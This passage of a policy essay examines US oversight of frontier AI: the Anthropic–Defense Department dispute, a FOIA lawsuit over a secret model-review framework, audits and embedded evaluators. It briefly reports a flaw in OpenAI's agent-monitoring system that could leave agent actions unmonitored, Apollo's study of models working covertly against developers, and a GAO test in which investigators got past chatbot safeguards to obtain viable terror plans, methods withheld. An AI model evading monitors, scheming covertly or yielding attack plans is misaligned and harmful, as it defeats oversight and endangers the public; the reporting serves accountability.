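Even the status of the July 2025 agreement is unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers argued before Judge Lin that the company had not yet lost any federal contracts.

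The Washington ruling also makes it harder for a supplier to enforce a limit without going to court. A supplier that relies on a contract can't tell whether the customer is complying. It could train the model to refuse forbidden tasks, which requires no monitoring, but the court treated that as manipulation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", which gave the department reason to fear that a defence system might fail when needed. If the department agreed, a supplier could instead have an inspector with a security clearance check usage logs and report breaches to both sides. That would make the limit auditable without giving the company any control over an operation.

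### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises its brief in the Washington case, which argued that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, argued more narrowly in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems. A commander who relies on a model can't wait for a company to decide whether an operation fits its terms of service, and a supplier that can withhold its product at that moment has some power over the outcome, even if it means no harm.

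Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but replied that a supplier may choose what it sells. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. If that is right, Anthropic's refusal left the military free to do whatever the law allows with another company's model. Lin recorded in a March order, reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the department could stop using Claude.

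The disagreement depends on how easily the military can switch suppliers. Anthropic described itself in 2024 as the first company to put frontier models on classified networks, and in 2026 the department allowed itself six months to replace them. A refusal during such a period could constrain operations. This is a reason to settle the permitted uses before the department depends on a model, and to require a supplier to continue service while the department switches, but it doesn't justify forbidding military contractors to buy the same supplier's products for unrelated work.

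The democratic argument is also a reason for Congress to act. A statute on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind the department whichever company it bought from, and a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would automatically include the new limits. Congress has so far left most limits on autonomous weapons to department policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite.

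## What governments may keep secret, and how records requests test it

The Intercept got the Defense Department's AI contracts through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that lets anyone ask a US agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a judge can overrule its refusal. FOIA gives outsiders a way to see terms that both parties would rather hide. The Protect Democracy Project is using it to seek the text of the review framework, so far without success.

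### From request to lawsuit

A requester has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them. The agency doesn't have to answer questions or write anything new, so if an official made a promise by telephone, there is nothing to request. FOIA also doesn't cover the president's closest advisers. Courts have ruled that the National Security Council is not an agency under FOIA. The Office of the National Cyber Director accepts that it is one, and its *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) proposes rules for handling requests. A White House that wanted to hide a future review process could run it from an office that FOIA doesn't cover.

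On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy wrote to the cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which officials and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. The White House announced Gold Eagle in July.

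An agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply with a request, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. Many agencies take far longer, because the main consequence of lateness is that the requester may sue. The Justice Department told another nonprofit it would need 620 days to process a request for one legal memo, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

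A requester can ask for expedited processing, and the agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it. An organisation that mainly publishes information must show an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. Courts ask whether the subject is pressing now and whether delay would harm an important interest. The test dates from 2001, when a court refused Mohamed Al-Fayed faster access to records related to the deaths of his son and Princess Diana because the story was no longer unfolding.

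Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that new models were already passing through a review that outsiders could not examine, and that Congress would soon decide whether to renew the legal protections behind Gold Eagle, due to lapse on 30 September. The cyber director's office had replied to the group's records request on 17 August, saying it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed within two days. The Treasury and the export-control bureau missed the ten-day deadline, and the science office asked for the request to be sent another way.

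On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked the judge to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by the end of the month. Judges seldom set such deadlines, but have done so when records would soon lose their value, as with documents about the US census before the count closed.

After the two sides agreed on how to proceed, the science office released 132 pages in mid-September with nearly everything blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) joked that the mostly blank pages might be the policy. The pages revealed little except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

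On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the terms of Gold Eagle that officials had given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. Narrowing a request leaves the agency with less to search and fewer reasons for delay. Protect Democracy also gave up its general request for records about which developers officials had invited or considered.

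The agencies' answer came on 30 October, 12 weeks after the original request. It's hard to tell how much time the lawsuit saved. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported 239 overdue requests at the end of March and 144 at the end of June, after processing 110 that quarter. At that speed it would have cleared the queue by late October anyway. But the lawsuit also produced a Vaughn index, a description of the withheld records that an agency doesn't owe an ordinary requester. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a court ruled that an agency must describe what it is withholding, because a requester can't argue about records without knowing what they are.

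### Thirty records, no pages

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the index, which Protect Democracy posted online. The government withheld every record its search for the narrowed request found.

| Records | Pages | Description in the index | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 document, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1, 3 and 5 |
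| 1 draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Includes discussion of legal authorities between the cyber director's office and Justice Department lawyers | 5 |
| 28 emails, one of them a Commerce Department letter, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | Messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may use a model before release | 1, 3 and 4 |
| 30 records | 60 | | |

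The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny noticed that two index entries share a page number, but counting each page once gives a total of 60.

The index does show that officials were still clearing individual customers under the new system, and not only during the improvised reviews of June and July. Its last message about trusted partners is dated 17 September, seven weeks after officials finished the framework. The index lists nothing described as terms for Gold Eagle. Either companies take part without written terms, or the search missed them. A requester can ask the judge to decide whether a search was adequate.

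The index's treatment of legal authority is also odd. The government identified a draft of the June executive order as the record on that subject, but the final order, which is public, doesn't name a statute that authorises the framework. Any fuller legal analysis may be in the files of the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue.

### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. A 2009 order by President Obama sets the current rules, which have three levels based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. A document is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage" to national security, Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The classifying official must be able to describe the harm, and the subject must fall into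 one of eight categories, such as intelligence methods, foreign relations, or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security.

Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They must normally mark each paragraph with its own classification level, so that a reader can see which parts are unclassified.

According to the complaint, a White House official told Axios in August that just because things were unclassified didn't mean the administration was going to "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy therefore assumed that the framework was unclassified and said it did not want the classified tests. But the October letter invoked Exemption 1 and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage", a phrase that does not exactly match any of the three definitions.

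Probably either some paragraphs were classified all along and the official spoke imprecisely, or officials classified the document after the request arrived. The 2009 order allows classification after a request, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification. A judge would want to know which happened. If the framework was already classified when officials briefed AI companies on 4 August, everyone in the room needed a security clearance.

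### Exemption 3: secrecy that another law requires

FOIA's Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires agencies to keep secret. That statute must either leave the agency no choice or set criteria for what to withhold. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite the exemption. The law on foreign-investment reviews is one such statute, so outsiders can't use FOIA to obtain the documents companies file with CFIUS.

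The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to withhold the framework and the emails. That law encourages companies to report cyberattacks by promising that the government will not publish what they share. But it protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which are technical information such as a description of a software flaw or a way of blocking an attack. Officials' rules for reviewing models don't look like either, and neither does the name of a bank on a list of approved customers. The government could argue that some passages repeat technical information from companies, but this would not justify withholding all seven pages.

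Exemptions 1 and 3 often overlap. In *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), as summarised by the Justice Department, both claims rested on protecting intelligence sources and methods, so the court could treat them as one question. The government can't combine them so easily here, because a document can be properly classified and still contain no cyber threat indicator.

### Exemption 4: confidential business information

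FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential if its owner normally keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. Before that ruling, agencies often had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency to foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, but judges disagree about how much this adds to the Supreme Court's test.

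According to the index, the 28 emails are secret because the names in them come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted. This is a strong argument for withholding the names, since few companies publish full customer lists. However, the emails are messages from officials to developers. A developer proposed the names, but the government decided which to approve, and that decision is not information it obtained from someone else. The 46 pages very likely contain more than names, and officials could black out the names and release the dates, the senders, the number of partners and any conditions.

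The same distinction would matter to anyone who requested CAISI's assessments of American models. Officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing them, but FOIA still applies to unpublished reports. Because government scientists produced the scores, even though developers supplied the models, a requester would have a reasonable argument that Exemption 4 doesn't cover the scores. Officials could still try to classify them.

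An agency normally has to warn a company before releasing information the company has marked as confidential, and the company can sue to stop the release. The requester may then have to wait for a second dispute to be resolved.

### Exemption 5: internal deliberation

Exemption 5 protects memos sent within or between agencies that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. In the October letter, the government claimed three privileges. The deliberative-process privilege covers advice and drafts that come before a decision, so that officials can be frank with one another. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice. The presidential communications privilege covers advice prepared for the president or his close advisers.

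The draft executive order is a typical deliberative document. It is dated three days after Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version, so it probably contains changes made to win his approval. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed what appears to be the text he declined to sign, but a leak doesn't usually oblige an agency to release a document.

The government has a weaker case for withholding the framework. The deliberative privilege doesn't protect rules an agency has adopted, which lawyers call its "working law". In August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also commented on a draft. Those companies have their own interests, so a judge may doubt that the document stayed within the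 government, as Exemption 5 requires.

Sharing the document also weakens the claim to attorney-client privilege. Protect Democracy lost an earlier case about legal advice on a military strike. The Justice Department's *Protect Democracy Project, Inc. v. DOD* (2018) reports that the court protected an outline by government lawyers partly because it found no evidence that anyone had disclosed the advice beyond a small group of officials.

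That leaves the presidential privilege, which can cover final documents as well as drafts. In 2013 a judge in the same Washington court ordered the release of a directive by President Obama on overseas development, because the government had circulated it widely among agencies as policy for them to carry out. Officials have shared the framework more widely than that, since they also showed it to companies. The government could reply that the text was advice for Trump to approve, and outsiders can't check this without the index's supporting evidence.

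Two other cases show that the administration relies heavily on this privilege. *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, from the civil-liberties group ACLU, tracks a suit over a secret memo that declares military attacks on suspected drug boats lawful. The ACLU (2026) argued that the Defense Department had adopted the memo as working law. The U.S. government (2026) answered that the memo was confidential advice to the president on whether to take military action. At a hearing, the government's lawyer claimed that the privilege covers even records containing binding agency law, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*.

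CBS News reported that the judge rejected the deliberative and attorney-client claims but was still considering the presidential privilege claim. In November the Justice Department used that privilege to withhold its legal analysis of Trump's acceptance of a jet from Qatar. If the boat-strikes judge accepts the argument about binding law, the government could use it to withhold the AI framework even if its other claims fail. The ruling would not bind the court in Washington, but the government's lawyers would cite it.

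### How far judges defer

In principle, FOIA favours the requester. The judge reviews the refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly, and makes the agency prove that each one applies, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado restated in a case about a 2020 request. If part of a document is exempt, the agency must still release any non-exempt part it can reasonably separate.

Judges apply these rules less strictly when an agency claims that release would endanger national security. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges had no power to review whether a document was properly classified. Congress gave them that power the next year, but they still give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements. Judges in Washington generally accept an explanation of harm if it is logical or plausible, and orders to release classified material are rare.

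Courts have some reason for this caution, because a judge can't easily predict what a foreign intelligence service would learn from a detail that looks harmless, and nobody can undo a release. But officials are seldom punished for classifying too much, while releasing the wrong page might end their careers. A court that accepts every plausible statement will therefore uphold some secrecy that protects only the officials.

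Judges defer less to the government when it has contradicted itself. In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of much of a legal memo on killing an American citizen with a drone, largely because officials had already defended the same reasoning in public. Protect Democracy can point to the official's remark that the framework was unclassified and to the briefings for companies. Neither amounts to publishing the text, so the precedent helps only a little. But the remark and the briefings do give the judge a reason to demand a fuller explanation or to read the seven-page document in private.

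On 6 November Bot Mutiny reported that it had found no court ruling on the government's grounds. Each side would usually now ask for judgment based on sworn statements. The ACLU sued over the boat-strikes memo in December 2025 and got its first ruling nearly ten months later, in September 2026. The two sides were still filing arguments in November. At the same pace, the court would rule on the AI framework around the end of June 2027, and developers would probably have released several more models under the framework by then.

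### Which terms need secrecy

The legal claims cover whole documents, but the reasons for secrecy apply to particular kinds of information. Some of the eight kinds below would be dangerous to publish, while others would be useful only for checking whether the government follows its own rules.

| Information | Harm from publishing it | What officials could publish safely |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train models on them, and some could help attackers | The subjects tested and how officials score the answers |
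| Exact thresholds | A developer could aim just below them | Who sets them, and how often they change |
| Unrepaired vulnerabilities | Attackers could use them | A description after the repair |
| Customer lists | Rivals could approach the customers, and hackers could target those with early access | The number of partners, their industries and the selection criteria |
| Participating developers | Little | The names |
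| Legal authority | Little, unless the analysis describes intelligence work | The statutes and the main reasoning |
| Deadlines | None for general rules | The full rules |
| Appeal rights | None | The full rules |

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions. If a developer trained a model on the questions, a low score would no longer show that the model was safe. The same concern applies to an exact pass mark, though less strongly. OpenAI publishes a description of the "critical" level of hacking ability without showing rivals how to stay under it, and the government could do the same. Overseers with security clearances can check the secret tests.

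A government should keep a vulnerability secret only until the software company has fixed it and users have had time to install the fix. Security researchers already work this way, often giving a company 90 days before they publish. If a government never publishes, other companies may not know to check their own products for the same mistake.

Customer lists are a harder case, because a hostile government that knew which hospitals or banks could use an unreleased model might try to steal access from the one with the weakest security. It would also learn which institutions had not been able to use the model to find their own security flaws. This danger mostly ends when the model goes on general sale. GPT-5.6 has been on general sale since July, so publishing OpenAI's June list would now reveal little about who has access to what. The commercial reason for secrecy may last longer, because a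 customer list can help a rival's sales staff at any time. Officials could ask partners whether they object to being named, and some would probably welcome the publicity.

These reasons for secrecy don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners. The government wrote the criteria, so they are not a company's secret, and knowing, for instance, that a partner must run critical infrastructure wouldn't help a thief.

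The names of participating developers are already partly public. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the August briefing had agreed to the arrangement. An agency can't withhold a company's name merely because the company would find publicity awkward.

The government's best argument for keeping its legal authority secret is that lawyers give franker advice in private. But officials can protect that advice and still name the statute they rely on, because they don't have to release the memo that discusses its weaknesses. If there is no such statute, admitting it might embarrass them, but the 2009 order forbids them to classify information to avoid embarrassment.

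The order already gives the maximum length of the government's early access. Publishing the other time limits, such as how soon officials must tell a developer whether its model is covered, would not reveal the launch date of any particular model. Knowing that a developer can appeal, or to whom, would not help an attacker. No exemption protects rules from disclosure just because officials may dislike having companies quote them back.

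The government could still argue that harmless details become useful in combination. Protect Democracy's brief cites Axios' report that developers will keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and log everyone who uses it. A spy who also knew the address, the schedule and the agency in charge would have a better chance of getting in, which is a good reason to withhold the address and the schedule. But the foreign-investment committee handles equally sensitive material, and its deadlines, the factors it considers and its penalties are in published law, while individual cases stay confidential. The AI framework could also publish its rules and keep individual reviews confidential.

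### How British law compares

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also gives public bodies 20 working days to reply. Someone who gets a refusal first asks the body to reconsider, then complains to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order disclosure. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. The complaint is free and doesn't require a lawyer, so it is much easier than an American lawsuit.

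The main legal difference is that Britain applies a public-interest test. Under section 24, a British body may withhold information when this is required to safeguard national security, but it must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. An American judge who finds that a document is properly classified doesn't weigh its value to the public. A British minister can certify that national security requires withholding the information, and the tribunal can cancel the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it.

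Section 23 is much stricter. It exempts anything that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, without weighing the public interest in disclosure. The agencies covered include GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of it. A British counterpart to the American framework would probably involve both. The deadlines and appeal rights in that counterpart might then be secret because the same passages described GCHQ's role, even if nobody could identify any harm from releasing them. British law could therefore be less open than American law, which requires officials to claim some damage from the release of a classified page.

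Under section 43, the body has to show that disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, or would be likely to, and then apply the public-interest test. These requirements are harder to satisfy than the American rule on business information, which mainly depends on whether the owner keeps the information private. A company that gave UK AISI details of an unreleased model could also rely on section 41, which protects information supplied in confidence. The text of a negotiated agreement usually falls outside section 41, because neither side supplied it to the other.

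A separate set of rules covers environmental information, which can include a data centre's energy and water use. Public bodies must presume in favour of release, and they can't use commercial confidentiality to withhold information about emissions. Residents near a proposed data centre may therefore learn more from a records request than people asking how the government tests the models inside it.

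In *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025), a British tribunal ordered the tax authority, HMRC, to confirm or deny whether it held information about its use of AI in checking companies' claims for research tax relief. A tax adviser had requested the information. HMRC first indicated that it held such information but would not release it. Later, with the Commissioner's support, it refused to confirm or deny whether it held any, relying on an exemption for tax collection and arguing that fraudsters could exploit the answer. The tribunal found this risk too speculative and thought that secrecy itself could damage taxpayers' trust.

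The decision is a limited precedent. It didn't concern national security, where judges would give officials more room, and first-level tribunal decisions don't bind later tribunals. It also required officials only to say whether the information existed, not to release it. Still, the tribunal asked how disclosure would cause the harm that officials predicted, and the American government has yet to explain how disclosing the framework's deadlines and appeal rights would cause harm.

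A British request can also succeed without a dispute. In reply to an ordinary request from a consultancy, the technology department admitted that it had run no trials under its memorandum with OpenAI. The consultancy had asked about numbers and results, which were easier for the department to disclose than the companies' documents. But a department can release only what it has recorded, and a memorandum that requires no reports from either side gives officials little reason to keep records.

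## Auditors and official overseers

A records request covers only existing documents, and officials can refuse to release those. An auditor can go into a company or agency, examine the evidence and question the people involved. The public gets the auditor's conclusion, but most of the evidence stays private. Outsiders therefore have to trust the auditor instead of the company or agency being audited.

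### What an audit needs

The company in the earlier example promised to give government testers every new model thirty days before release. To check that promise, an auditor needs criteria that define a new model and specify when the thirty days begin. Without them, two competent auditors could read the same delivery log and reach opposite conclusions.

The auditor also needs access to the log, the models and the staff who can explain any gaps. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has defined four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI argues a credible audit depends on deep access. The investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, at first got only two days on site at OpenAI, later extended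 to six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

An auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of its debt.

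A good audit can still leave the public poorly informed if the published report is thin. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had also agreed not to disclose what OpenAI redacted.

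An audit also needs someone to act on its findings and someone else to check the result. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Listed companies face more pressure to act on a financial auditor's findings, because they must file the auditor's opinion with their annual accounts, and regulators and investors react to a bad one.

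### The Accord's deadlines

The White House Accord called for outside auditors in September but set no date. On 3 December 2026 officials from Trump's AI task force met the signatories and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

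These dates make part of the Accord auditable, because from January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that has not hired an auditor faces only bad publicity.

An auditor hired on 31 December may have no criteria for the first month, because the standards aren't due until the end of January. The board committees could meet on the day the standards appear and have little to review beyond management's own account. The White House also refers to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, a company with strict standards could fail an audit that one with lax standards would pass.

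It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. Business Standard notes that the Accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has written that its new arrangements with four outside groups support its commitments under the Accord. One of the four, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing. An accounting firm with no experience of AI models might also qualify as an auditor.

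None of the announced dates is for publishing an auditor's report or the auditor's name. The board committee that receives a bad finding has no deadline for acting on it and no duty to delay a release.

The task force could press for answers. Trump created it in October as the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company audits. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. The December meeting suggests the group now at least tracks progress. Publishing a list of the companies' auditors in January would take it almost no effort.

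### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work with whatever a developer chose to send them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests for OpenAI and Anthropic as "informal" and calls for formal arrangements with guaranteed access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place evaluators inside his company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

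Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. But the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

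METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can redact passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the content. These terms came out of hard bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

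Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate arrangement, in which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them described their terms separately, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with METR's team at Anthropic.

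| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of internal risk teams | No company veto | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers; six people, four months | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports | Redactions, which Apollo can describe; OpenAI must confirm what staff say |
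| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | After redaction | One run only; a second study awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, test results, safety documents and approved researchers | After redaction | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
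| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" | Some findings | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. It may not demand that Apollo redact a finding just because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules about staff are more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. A company can fairly object to unchecked gossip in a published report, but asking it to confirm a remark may reveal who made it. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise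 State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

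The access is clearly less than Altman promised, but the assessors' tasks matter more for judging whether a company keeps its agreements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) includes that job in its description of embedded evaluators, but METR's published task does not specifically include Anthropic's promises to governments, such as the earlier access for testers that it offered after the June export order.

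### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

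Most auditors will not have donors like these. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, though it said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's reputation as well as its client's. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A paid contractor seems unlikely to meet that standard fully. If all the developers paid into a fund and someone else chose the auditors, much of the problem would go away.

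Anthropic compares METR's team with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners home, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and no contract could give it a regulator's powers. Anthropic could end METR's access by taking back the laptops, though this would look bad if METR had just found a problem. The question of continued access arises sooner at OpenAI, where Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. OpenAI decides whether they return, which gives them some reason to be agreeable.

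Evaluators can also leave. If METR stopped working with Anthropic and explained why, customers and investors would notice. The threat of leaving is probably METR's best protection, though METR can carry it out only once.

### Public bodies that can see secret terms

Some public bodies can demand documents that companies and agencies would not show an invited evaluator. In the United States, agencies cannot use FOIA exemptions to withhold information from Congress, whose committees can issue subpoenas and hear classified evidence in closed sessions. Democratic members got no answers from the Commerce Department about CAISI, but their party will control both chambers from January 2027 and decide which subpoenas to issue. The administration could still claim executive privilege, and the court case might not end until after the models in question had been replaced.

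Inspectors general work inside the executive branch. They can read their agency's records, subpoena documents from companies and report to Congress, but they can only recommend changes. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine CAISI's agreements, and the NSA's could examine that agency's part in the review framework. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which refused to release the framework, is part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. Inspectors general have also been less secure in their jobs since January 2025, when Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

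The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term. It can get information about the Defense Department's AI deals that the public cannot. Under federal law, a prototype agreement worth more than $5 million must generally let the GAO examine the company's records, though there is an exception for some companies with no recent agreements allowing such access. The GAO could therefore try to find out whether the department kept to the limits in its contract with OpenAI, if a congressional committee asked.

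In November 2026 the GAO published an investigation it had carried out without any company's consent. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how people could misuse commercial AI. In covert tests that spring, investigators used ordinary accounts on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk (2026).

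The GAO named the four products, described the two scenarios and reported that outside experts had judged the plans viable. It withheld the prompts, the methods for bypassing the safeguards, the technical recipes and which chatbot had produced which plan. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the investigators cited safety for leaving out the prompts and recipes. Safety doesn't obviously explain why the GAO didn't match chatbots to plans, since an attacker gains little from knowing which company did worse in a single test. But the GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products, so matching them might have misled readers.

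All four companies replied in the report. Anthropic fairly objected that the GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without them. OpenAI wrote that its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind three answers that had fallen short of its policies. Readers can therefore see the finding, its limits and the companies' defence without learning how to repeat the attack.

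The investigation was independent, its report was public, and ordinary customer access was enough to answer its question. But nobody has to act on its findings. The GAO usually makes recommendations to agencies, but this time there was no agency to direct them to. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate homeland security committee, has promised that one of the committee's first hearings will be on AI safety.

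British committees have less power to force answers. They can formally call for people and papers, but they have no practical way to punish a minister who refuses, so they rely on publicity. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in and what rules required companies to report such incidents. She gave him two weeks to reply and told him she intended to publish both letters.

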